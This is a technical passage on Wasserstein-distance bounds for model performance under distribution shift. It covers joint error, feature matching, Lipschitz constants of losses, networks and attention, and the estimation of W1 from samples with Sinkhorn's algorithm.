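Courty and colleagues suggest setting α to one divided by the largest distance between a source and a target input. This worked very well in two of their three experiments, and cross-validation sometimes found a better value. But neither method can verify φ, because that would require target labels.

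### The joint error

The sum R_Q(h\*) + R_P(h\*) is called the joint error when h\* is the model in the class that makes it smallest. It appears in many bounds for domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, show where it comes from. Let D_P(h,h\*) be the expected disagreement between the predictions of h and h\* on P, and D_Q(h,h\*) the same on Q. For a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality,

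R_P(h) ≤ R_P(h\*) + D_P(h,h\*)
≤ R_P(h\*) + D_Q(h,h\*) + L · W1(P_X,Q_X)
≤ R_Q(h) + L · W1(P_X,Q_X) + [R_P(h\*) + R_Q(h\*)].

The second line applies the fixed-model bound to the disagreement, which involves no labels, so a distance between inputs is enough. L is now the Lipschitz constant of the disagreement, and Redko and colleagues choose the distance so that L is 1. The target labels enter the bound only through the joint error.

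A richer class of models does not tighten the bound in the two-point example. If the class allows slopes up to s, where s is at most 50, the predictions at the two points can differ by at most 0.02s. The joint error is then 1 − 0.02s, while L · W1 can be as large as 0.02s. These two terms and the loss of 0.1 on Q then add up to 1.1 for any such s.

Unlabelled target data cannot reveal the joint error, because different target labels can be consistent with the same inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a related result about error rates, which a small example can illustrate. At the substitute hospital, half the patients have a disease. A dark spot appears on 90% of their scans and on 30% of the scans of healthy patients. A model that diagnoses the disease whenever it finds a spot is wrong for 20% of patients. At the target hospital, 84%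 of the unlabelled scans have a spot. There are two simple explanations:

- The disease is more common, affecting 90% of patients, and spots are as frequent among sick and healthy patients as before. The model's error rate is then 12%.
- A spot means what it did before, a 75% chance of disease, but more patients have one. The error rate is then 23%.

More unlabelled scans would only make the 84% figure more precise. Choosing between the explanations requires diagnoses or outside knowledge, such as how common the disease is at the target hospital.

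Some methods leave out the joint error and train an encoder, the part of a model that turns inputs into features, to make the two feature distributions match. Redko and colleagues warned that minimising the distance alone can match positive substitute examples with negative target examples. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. The substitute distribution Q is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. The target distribution P is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both. An encoder that adds 1 to every substitute input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so their distance is zero, but label 1 is now the upper half for Q and the lower half for P. Any classifier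 using these features has error rates on Q and P that add up to 1, so one that is perfect on Q is wrong on all of P.

Matching features also does harm when class frequencies differ between the substitute and target data. Suppose 50% of patients at the substitute hospital and 90% at the target hospital have a disease. If the feature distributions are identical, any classifier using those features diagnoses the same share of patients at both hospitals. Its error rate at each hospital is at least the difference between that share and the true share, so the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence, but in this example their bound is only about 7 points.

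In 2019 experiments with small networks and three collections of digit images, feature matching raised accuracy on the target quickly for fewer than ten iterations. Target accuracy then declined gradually while training accuracy on the substitute data kept rising, so someone monitoring only the substitute data would have missed the decline.

### Comparing classes by their inputs

A penalty for each label change makes sense only if the two datasets use the same labels. *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, 2020) removes this requirement by representing each label as the distribution of the inputs with that label. The distance between two labels is the Wasserstein distance between those distributions. The distance between two examples combines this label distance with the ordinary distance between their inputs. Optimal transport then uses the combined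 distance to compute a distance between whole datasets, even if one contains cars and the other contains dogs.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested whether the distance predicts transfer, the benefit of training on one dataset before fine-tuning on another. Across pairs of image datasets, mostly of handwritten characters, the correlation between distance and benefit was −0.59. It was −0.85 when they altered one digit dataset and transferred each version to a second digit dataset. For text classification with BERT and 100 labelled examples per target class, it was also −0.59. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) uses random projections of the data to compute a version of the distance much faster, and finds comparable correlations.

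These correlations concern models that are trained further on target labels, so the label names do not matter. Like the Risk distance, the dataset distance is zero between a dataset and a copy with "benign" and "malignant" switched, because both contain the same two groups of scans. Fine-tuning can correct the switched names, but a fixed model cannot adjust to them. The distance can therefore help in choosing pre-training data, but it does not bound the fixed-model gap.

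Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, nevertheless tried to derive such a bound. Let W_C be the Wasserstein distance when matching two examples costs the distance between their inputs plus c times the distance between their classes. For two-class problems, their theorem states

R_P(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + k · L_h · W_C(P,Q) + 2kMδ,

where k is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in each argument and M limits the size of labels and predictions. The theorem requires a condition called probabilistic cross-Lipschitzness. Take the classes that the cheapest plan matches, and draw one substitute input and one target input from them independently. The probability that their labels differ by more than λ times the distance between the inputs must be at most δ. The weight c must be at least λ/L_h.

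The theorem is false as stated, as switching the labels shows. Suppose each class has ten equally likely images, all images are at least 1 apart, and the target data are the same images with the labels switched. W_C is zero because each substitute class contains the same images as its matched target class. Two independent draws from matched classes are the same image with probability 0.1 and otherwise at least 1 apart, so the condition holds with λ = 1 and δ = 0.1. With absolute loss, k, M, L_h and c can all be 1. For a model that is perfect on the substitute data, the theorem gives a target loss of at most 0.2, but the actual loss is 1.

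The proof's error is in applying Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality to functions of both inputs at once. This step works if the condition holds for every pair of inputs from matched classes. But then inputs from matched classes with different labels must be at least 1/λ apart, which excludes both switched labels and the two-point example unless λ is at least 50.

The experimental evidence for the class-wise distance does not depend on the theorem. Just and colleagues plotted validation performance against distance for several datasets and models, and performance fell as the distance grew. They rescaled the distances to put the curves on a common scale, so the plot supports using the distance to rank training sets for one task, but not to calculate an expected loss. Their method also needs labelled target data. The main experiments used gradients of the transport distance to find bad training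 examples and assumed 10,000 validation examples, though the method still beat the alternatives with 500.

### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

If some target labels are available, it is possible to estimate how much of a bound comes from the inputs and how much from the labels. Earlier bounds, including one by Zhao and colleagues, measured concept shift by comparing the two labelling rules at the same input. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this comparison is undefined wherever one distribution has inputs that the other lacks. They compare labels at matched inputs instead. First they find a transport plan between Q_X and P_X, with a small entropy penalty that makes the plan unique and faster to compute. The cost of this plan is the covariate shift, S_cov. The concept shift, S_con, is the average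 Wasserstein distance between the label distributions at the two ends of each matched pair. Their bound is

R_P(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + k_h · L_h · S_cov + k_y · S_con,

where k_h and k_y are the largest rates at which the loss changes with the prediction and with the label.

In the two-point example, with the entropy penalty set to zero, S_cov is 0.02 and S_con is 1. Because L_h is 0, the bound is 0.1 + 0 + 1 = 1.1, and the true target loss is 0.9. The whole increase comes from the concept term, even though P and Q have the same labelling rule. A large S_con may therefore mean that labels vary sharply over the distance between matched inputs, and does not prove that the relation between input and label has changed.

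The DataShifts algorithm estimates both terms from labelled samples. For the inputs, it splits each sample in half and uses the distances within each dataset to correct the distance between datasets for sampling error. For the labels, it averages the differences between matched examples. Noise in the labels biases this average upwards, which makes the bound looser but still valid. The proof that the label estimate converges assumes that label distributions change at a limited rate with the input, which is the assumption missing from input-only comparisons. A similar proof in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the same assumption.

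Chen and Xia tested DataShifts on data from a competition to predict how mutations affect the temperature at which an enzyme changes state. The data covered about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. They trained a three-layer network on the largest family, using 20 features, and estimated the bound for each of the other 179. Most test errors were just below the estimated bounds, so the bounds were fairly tight. However, the estimates used measured temperatures from the target families. With the same measurements, one could estimate the target loss directly by averaging the model's errors, without a Lipschitz constant. DataShifts is therefore more useful for diagnosing the likely source of a failure than for predicting performance without target labels.

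Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, separate covariate shift from concept shift for conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to construct intervals that should contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is a yes-or-no outcome, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. They instead bound the change in coverage by √(2B · W), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's error distributions on P and Q, and B is the highest density of the errors on Q. They then bound W by a multiple of the covariate shift plus η times a concept-shift term. But η is infinite if the model's errors differ on two inputs with the same true value, which is common in practice. The decomposition is more useful as a training objective. On six datasets, a method based on it reduced coverage gaps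 to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method.

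## Finding a Lipschitz constant for the loss

The L in the bound is a Lipschitz constant for the function that takes a data point, here a scan and its diagnosis, to its loss. This function includes both the network and the loss function. Suppose the loss changes at a rate of at most L_out with the model's output, and the output changes at a rate of at most L_h with the input. For a fixed label, the loss then changes at a rate of at most L_out · L_h with the input, so one can bound the loss function and the network separately and multiply the results. The weight c accounts for changes of label, as before, so L is the larger of L_out · L_h and L_y/c.

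### Using one distance throughout

Changing units does not change L · W1, as with pixel values, but it makes published Lipschitz constants hard to compare. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) measures vectors by their root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. For a classifier with 3,072 inputs (a 32 × 32 colour image) and 10 outputs, an RMS constant of 1 corresponds to a Euclidean constant of √(10/3072), or about 0.057.

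Unlike a change of units, switching to a different kind of distance can change the bound. Under the max norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one entry. The Euclidean distance is at most √d times as large, where d is the number of entries, so multiplying a Euclidean constant by √d gives a valid max-norm constant. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this conversion. The conversion never tightens the bound and can loosen it by a factor of up to √d. If the substitute images differ from the target images in a single entry, W1 is the same under both distances, but L is 55 times larger under the max norm for the 3,072-entry images.

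It is better to compute L directly for the chosen distance. For a smooth loss, this means finding the gradient's largest size, measured by its Euclidean length for Euclidean distance and by the sum of its entries' absolute values for the max norm.

The distance can also ignore geometry. *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues, 2021) places any two different examples 1 apart, which gives the total variation bound again. Alternatively, the distance between two examples can be the difference between their losses. L is then 1, and W1 compares the distribution of the model's losses on P with that on Q. Xu derives a bound of this kind, and it is never larger than L · W1 for any other distance. However, it requires the model's losses on target examples, and averaging those losses estimates target performance directly, without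 a bound.

### Common losses

For a fixed label, these are the Lipschitz constants of some common losses:

| Loss | As a function of | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Prediction | 1 |
| Huber loss with threshold δ | Prediction | δ |
| Squared error | Prediction | 2M if errors never exceed M, otherwise infinite |
| Cross-entropy | Logits | √2 |
| Zero-one error | Logits | Infinite |
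| Ramp loss with width γ | Margin | 1/γ |

Huber loss is half the squared error for errors up to δ and a straight line beyond, so its slope never exceeds δ. The slope of squared error keeps growing with the error, so its Lipschitz constant can only be interpreted alongside the range of the data. If labels and predictions lie between 0 and 10, the constant is 20, but one record with an error of 1,000 raises it to at least 2,000.

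Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. The classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the loss is p − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit, and with respect to any other logit it is that class's probability. Those other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so their squares add up to at most (1 − p)². The gradient's length is therefore at most √2 · (1 − p), so √2 is a Lipschitz constant for the loss as a function of the logits. The length comes close to √2 only when the model is almost certain of one wrong class. As a function of p, cross-entropy has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope, −1/p, grows without bound in size as p approaches 0.

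The loss 1 − p is less steep and never exceeds 1. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) calculate that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½, rather than the 1 given in an earlier paper. So 1 − p has a constant of at most ½ with respect to the logits.

Zero-one error, which averages to the error rate, jumps at the decision boundary and needs a substitute. Define the margin as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that it is positive when the model is right. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line, and reaches 0 at a margin of γ. It is never below the zero-one error, so

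error rate on P ≤ average ramp loss on Q + (L_m/γ) · W1(P,Q).

Here L_m is the Lipschitz constant of the margin as a function of the input, and it is at most √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the logits. The distance between two examples with different labels must also be at least γ/L_m.

The choice of γ involves a trade-off. Suppose L_m is 2, a label change costs 1, and W1 is 0.05:

| Width γ | Ramp loss on Q | (L_m/γ) · W1 | Limit on the error rate |
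|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 20% | 24% |
| 1 | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 18% | 5% | 23% |

A wider ramp is less steep, but it penalises more examples that the model classifies correctly by a small margin.

A small L_m does not by itself make the loss's Lipschitz constant small. Newhouse and colleagues repeat an observation from earlier work that dividing a classifier's logits by its Lipschitz constant always produces a classifier with a constant of 1. The predicted classes stay the same, but the margins shrink by the same factor as L_m. To keep the ramp loss the same, γ must also shrink by that factor, which leaves L_m/γ unchanged.

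### From layers to a whole network

For most networks, we can find a Lipschitz constant by combining the constants of the network's parts. The constants multiply when one function feeds into another and add when the network adds two functions. In Euclidean distance, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the most by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz constant for a plain ReLU network.

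Developers usually compute spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early underestimates it. Newhouse and colleagues used two iterations per training step in their largest experiments, and the norms of some matrices ended up about 10% above the intended limit.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be a loose bound, as in a network that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer doubles only the first number, its second triples only the second number, and its third adds the two. A ReLU follows each of the first two layers. The spectral norms are 2, 3 and √2, so their product is 8.49. But the network computes 2·max(0, x₁) + 3·max(0, x₂), whose steepest slope is √(2² + 3²), or 3.61. The product is more than twice as large because it combines the doubling and the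 tripling as if both applied to the same direction.

This mismatch compounds in deep networks. Luo and colleagues describe an idealised case with wide layers, in which the direction each layer stretches most is random relative to the next layer. The product is then too large by a factor of about π for every layer after the first, or about 30,000 for ten layers. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so we cannot simply divide the product by this factor.

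LipSDP uses semidefinite programming to find tighter constants that are still guaranteed to hold. The product of norms uses only the fact that ReLU never enlarges the difference between two numbers. LipSDP also uses the fact that ReLU never reverses their order, so its output never falls when its input rises. The method assigns a non-negative weight to every hidden neuron and builds a matrix from these weights, the network's layers and a candidate value for L². If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the candidate is a valid upper bound on L². Semidefinite programming searches for the weights that allow the lowest candidate. In the example, weights of 1/4 and 1 in the first hidden layer and 1/4 and 1/9 in the second prove that L² is at most 13, which is the exact value.

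The search becomes too slow for very large networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) builds on ECLipsE-Fast, a faster method that avoids the search. ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the same weight, which it calculates from the layers processed so far.

| Method | Constant for the example |
|---|---|
| Product of norms | 8.49 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.65 |
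| LipSDP | 3.61 |
| Exact value | 3.61 |

Syed and Hu derive several other formulas for the weights. Each gives a valid constant, but nobody can tell in advance which will give the lowest one for a particular network, so one can compute them all and keep the smallest.

LipSDP does not always find the exact constant, and no efficient method is likely to. A ReLU network has a different gradient for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and 100 hidden neurons allow up to 2^100 patterns. Luo and colleagues cite proofs that computing the exact constant is NP-hard and that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even approximating it well is intractable. Integer programming can find exact constants for some distances, including the max norm, but the search can take exponential time.

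### Attention

The product rule fails for standard transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because of a component called self-attention. Self-attention replaces the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, where the weights depend on dot products between the vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

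The simplest case has three tokens, the numbers 0, s and −s, and learned weights that all equal 1. The token at 0 has a dot product of zero with every token, so it weights all three equally and its output is 0. Raising it slightly shifts weight towards s and away from −s. Its output changes at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3. The rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

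The constant is finite if the inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that when no token's vector is longer than R, the constant for n tokens is at most a multiple of √n that depends on R and the learned weights. If R and the norms of the weight matrices are all 1, their formula gives a bound of about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. They also measured local constants in the language models BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text, the constant grew roughly like the fourth root of n, so it roughly doubled when the text became 16 times longer. On inputs constructed to make attention as sensitive as possible, it grew like √n, as the theorem allows.

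Most transformers limit the size of attention's inputs with a normalisation layer that first rescales each token's vector. But dividing a vector by its length magnifies small changes when the vector is close to zero, so normalisation has no finite Lipschitz constant either unless the developers add a small positive number to the divisor. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code of LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to be Lipschitz, sets this number to zero in one place, which may rule out any finite bound.

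Another remedy is to change attention itself. Kim and colleagues compute the weights from the squared distance between tokens instead of their dot product, and use the same matrix for two of the learned transformations. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size, although their bound in the Euclidean norm still grows slightly faster than √n.

### The cost of enforcing a small constant

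Developers can also keep the constant small during training. Newhouse and colleagues did this for transformers by limiting the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also removed normalisation layers and changed the residual connections. An ordinary residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so even a block with a constant of 1 can double the network's constant. Over 24 connections, the constant can grow by a factor of about 17 million. Their version takes a weighted average, with 23/24 of the input and 1/24 of the block's output, which keeps the constant at 1.

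They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

Matching the ordinary model took four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of 10^264. With a constant that large, L · W1 is useless for any measurable distance between datasets. The bound grows so fast with the limit on weight norms because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on the size of its inputs. When the limit is 1, no activation (a vector inside the network) can exceed an RMS size of 1. With higher limits, activations can grow from layer to layer, which increases attention's constant.

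The model's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound of 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the constrained model was operating far from the worst case that the bound assumes. Newhouse and colleagues calculated the bound by multiplying and adding the components' constants, and left tighter methods to future work.

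Smaller problems allow much smaller constants. A transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On CIFAR-10, they compared two simple networks that both classified about 45% of images correctly, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Converting these RMS constants to Euclidean distance, with cross-entropy as the loss, gives about 1.2 and 615. If W1 were 1, the first network's expected cross-entropy could change by at most about 1.2. The second network's bound would be about 615, far above 2.3, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability. The first network also kept more of its accuracy when an adversary altered the images.

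Both the choice of optimizer and the limit on weights affected this trade-off. Muon, which limits the spectral norm of each update, performed better at a given Lipschitz bound than the more common AdamW. With Muon, ordinary weight decay also limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix. A step of size η adds at most η to the norm, and decay at rate λ removes a fraction λη of it, so the two balance at a norm of 1/λ. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* uses essentially this limit to bound the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's margin. The guarantee can still be weak, because with λ = 0.1 the product of the norms of ten layers can be about 10^10. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions such constrained transformers can approximate.

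### Local constants and observed gradients

A local constant covers only a chosen region, so it can be much smaller than a global constant, which covers every possible input, including images that no scanner would produce. In the three-layer example, if x₂ is negative in all the data, the network reduces to 2·max(0, x₁) and its constant falls from 3.61 to 2. Local constants can also be certified. For example, Fast-Lip, which Luo and colleagues review, finds the neurons that stay active or inactive throughout a small ball around an input and uses them to bound the gradient anywhere in that ball.

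For the fixed-model bound, the Lipschitz constant must hold over a region that contains both the substitute and the target data. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm in it. A constant certified only in small balls around the substitute scans is not guaranteed to hold for target scans outside those balls.

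Measuring gradients at a sample of points takes much less computation, but it gives an estimate of L instead of a guaranteed upper bound. Every measured gradient norm is at most L, so the largest one is only a lower bound on L. CLEVER, another method in Luo and colleagues' review, estimates the maximum by sampling gradients around an input and fitting a distribution to the largest values, but the estimate can still be too low.

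Other methods use a high quantile of the gradient norms measured on a dataset, as TRACE does with the 0.99 quantile. A quantile is less sensitive to a few extreme examples and can help rank models. If two classifiers have similar margins, the one with smaller gradients on the same data is probably less sensitive to small shifts. But the examples that a quantile leaves out can matter. If 1% of the data moves a distance of 0.1 where the loss has a slope of 500, the expected loss changes by 0.5, and the 0.99 quantile may not reflect this.

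Even the largest gradient over both datasets can be zero when the average loss differs between them. Suppose the data are points on a line, and the loss is 0 up to 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at 0.6, and stays at 1. All of Q lies near 0 and all of P near 1. Every gradient measured on either dataset is zero, so the estimated bound is zero, but the true gap is 1. The transport plan carries all the mass across the slope between 0.4 and 0.6, where there are no data. The true Lipschitz constant is 5, which gives a valid bound of about 5. Measuring gradients along the lines between matched examples would probably reveal this slope, but a narrower one could still fall between the measured points.

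## Estimating the Wasserstein distance from samples

The other factor in the bound, W1(P,Q), is a distance between two distributions that nobody observes in full. A hospital has a sample of its own scans and a sample of the other hospital's, and can only compute the distance between the samples. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw n examples at random from the target data and n from the substitute data. If patients have several scans each, take one scan per patient, because scans of the same patient are not independent.
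2. Choose the space in which to compare examples and a distance d on it. L must use the same distance, and for labelled examples d includes the price c of a label change.
3. Compute the distance between every target example and every substitute example. These n² numbers form the cost matrix C.
4. Find the cheapest transport plan between the two samples.
5. Allow for the difference between the samples and the distributions they came from.

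For images, the space in which distances are measured matters a great deal. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) consider distances between raw pixels often unstable and semantically meaningless. In *TRACE*, their method for judging whether a retrained model can safely replace an old one, they instead compare features from an image network. Using feature distances in a bound is valid only under conditions described in the next section.

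### The linear program

Let P_n be the distribution that puts mass 1/n on each target example in the sample, and Q_n the same for the substitute examples. A transport plan is a table π in which π_ij is the mass that moves between target example i and substitute example j. The cheapest plan solves a linear program:

minimise Σ_ij C_ij π_ij

subject to Σ_j π_ij = 1/n for every i, Σ_i π_ij = 1/n for every j, and π_ij ≥ 0.

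W1(P_n,Q_n) is the minimum average distance over all transport plans between the empirical distributions P_n and Q_n. When the two samples are the same size, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, so W1(P_n,Q_n) is the average distance between paired points in the best matching.

Suppose each hospital has three scans, each scan has two features, and the distance between two scans is the sum of the absolute differences in their features. The rows of this cost matrix are target scans and the columns are substitute scans:

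| | (1, 0) | (2, 3) | (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| **(2, 1)** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **(4, 0)** | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The total distance is smallest, at 7, when (0, 0) is paired with (0, 2), (2, 1) with (2, 3), and (4, 0) with (1, 0). So W1(P_n,Q_n) is 7/3, or about 2.33. Pairing the two closest scans first, (0, 0) with (1, 0), gives a total of at least 9, because the other four scans then add at least 8.

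We can confirm this without trying all six matchings by assigning the numbers 0, 0 and 3 to the rows and 0, 2 and 2 to the columns. Every entry in the matrix is at least the sum of its row and column numbers. Any plan moves a third of the mass through each row and each column, so its cost is at least (0 + 0 + 3 + 0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 7/3. These numbers play the role of the haulier's prices in the duality theorem.

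Exact solvers take time roughly proportional to the cube of the sample size, so ten times as many examples take about a thousand times as long. Papp and Sherlock used exact solvers for samples of up to 1,000 in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (2022). If each example is a single number, sorting both samples and pairing them in order is enough, which is fast even for millions of examples.

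### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, made the computation several orders of magnitude faster by slightly changing the problem. In one common form, the new objective is the transport cost plus a penalty, which is ε times the KL divergence between the plan and random pairing, where every π_ij is 1/n². The penalty favours plans that spread each example's mass over several partners.

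The solution has a simple form, which *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes. Let K be the matrix with entries exp(−C_ij/ε), so that nearby pairs have large entries and distant pairs have small ones. The best plan is K with each row and each column multiplied by some positive number. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these numbers by repeating two steps:

- Rescale each row so that it sums to 1/n.
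- Rescale each column so that it sums to 1/n, which slightly disturbs the rows.

In the example with ε = 1, the first row of K is 0.368, 0.007 and 0.135, which sums to 0.510, so the algorithm multiplies the row by 0.654 to make the sum 1/3. After one round over all rows and columns, the row sums are 0.320, 0.439 and 0.241. After four rounds, they are all within 0.001 of 1/3. The final plan has a transport cost of 2.69, compared with 2.33 for the best matching, because it also moves some mass between scans that the best matching does not pair. With ε = 0.1, the transport cost would be 2.334, but a smaller ε generally requires more rounds and makes some entries of K so small that software has to work with their logarithms.

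Each round of Sinkhorn iteration takes about n² operations. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proves that the method can approximate the transport cost in time nearly proportional to the size of the cost matrix. Anjidani and colleagues report that graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of examples in seconds. For datasets with more than about 50,000 examples, they use random subsets.

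### Which values can stand in a bound

Any number that is at least W1 gives a valid bound, but a smaller number may not. The transport cost of Sinkhorn's plan can be used because no plan has a transport cost below W1(P_n,Q_n). It exceeds W1(P_n,Q_n) by at most ε · log n, because Sinkhorn's plan minimises transport cost plus ε times a KL penalty, and the best matching has a penalty of log n. For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the excess is at most 0.092. If the algorithm stops before the row sums are exact, the bound must also include the share of mass in the wrong rows times the largest possible distance.

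The minimum of the whole objective, including the KL penalty, also never underestimates the minimum transport cost between the samples. However, some software subtracts ε times the entropy of the plan instead of adding the KL penalty. This gives the same plan, but the minimum is lower by 2ε · log n and can be negative.

The regularised cost between a dataset and itself is not zero. If half the data are at 0 and half at 1, the plan for ε = 1 moves 27% of the mass between the two points, although none needs to move. The transport cost is 0.27, and the objective including the penalty is 0.38. *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018) notes that the Sinkhorn "distance" is not technically a distance, and that moderate regularisation is typical in practice, so this bias can matter.

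The debiased Sinkhorn divergence corrects for the bias. Writing OT_ε for the minimum of the objective with the KL penalty, it is

S_ε(P,Q) = OT_ε(P,Q) − ½OT_ε(P,P) − ½OT_ε(Q,Q).

The Sinkhorn divergence is zero when P and Q are the same. It approximates W1 but cannot replace it in a bound, because it can fall below W1. Suppose P is half at 0 and half at 1, and all of Q is at 0.5. All the mass has to move 0.5, so W1 and OT_ε(P,Q) are both 0.5. With ε = 1, the correction subtracts 0.19, leaving a divergence of 0.31. With ε = 0.1, the divergence is 0.465, which is still below W1.

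Anjidani and colleagues use this divergence in place of W1, with squared Euclidean distances as the costs, so the result is in squared units. If Q were P shifted by 0.1, W1 would be 0.1 and the divergence 0.01. The divergence can help rank candidate models, which is their main use for it, but multiplying it by L does not give an upper bound on the change in loss.

Estimates from the dual form can also be too low. Wasserstein GANs, for example, train a network to find the function f, with Lipschitz constant at most 1, that best separates P from Q. Only the best such function gives W1, and training may not find it.

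### Sampling error

Even when computed exactly, W1(P_n,Q_n) usually differs from W1(P,Q), and on average it is too high. By duality, there is a function f with Lipschitz constant at most 1 whose means under P and Q differ by exactly W1(P,Q). The difference between the sample means of f equals W1(P,Q) on average, and W1(P_n,Q_n) is at least as large as that difference in every draw.

A single estimate can still be too low by chance, but rarely by much. Replacing one example changes W1(P_n,Q_n) by at most D/n, where D is the largest possible distance between two examples. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, use this fact to show that the distance between a sample and its own distribution stays close to its average. The same argument for two samples shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

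W1(P,Q) ≤ W1(P_n,Q_n) + D · √(log(1/δ)/n).

For 10,000 examples from each distribution and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.017D, whatever the dimension of the data. Anjidani and colleagues add terms that shrink only as n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. These terms are valid but far larger than necessary.

Dimension does affect how much too high the estimate is. By the triangle inequality, the excess is at most W1(P,P_n) + W1(Q,Q_n), the distances between the distributions and their own samples. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that the average of W1(P,P_n) is at most a constant times

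- n^(−1/2) in one dimension,
- n^(−1/2) · log(1 + n) in two dimensions,
- n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions.

The constant depends on the dimension and on how spread out the data are. The result holds for unbounded data as long as extreme values are rare enough.

The rate n^(−1/d) is unavoidable for data spread evenly over a cube. A cube with sides of length 1 can be divided into n small cubes with sides of length n^(−1/d). A random sample of n points leaves about 37% of the small cubes empty, and most of the mass in an empty one has to travel a distance comparable to the small cube's side. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is 8 times as much in three dimensions, 1,024 times in ten, and about 10^15 times in fifty.

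Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, worked out explicit constants. For data in a unit cube, with the max norm as the distance, no two examples are more than 1 apart. His formulas give these limits on the average of W1(P,P_n):

| Dimension | Limit with 10,000 examples | Examples needed for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 590 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 51,000 |
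| 5 | 0.33 | 4 million |
| 9 | 0.65 | 220 billion |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10^130 |

The limit of 1.8 in the last row is too large to be informative. Estimation is no easier with Euclidean distance. For ten-dimensional data in a ball of diameter 1, Fournier's limit falls below 1, the largest distance possible in that ball, only when the sample has about 38 million examples. These are upper limits, so the actual error may be smaller.

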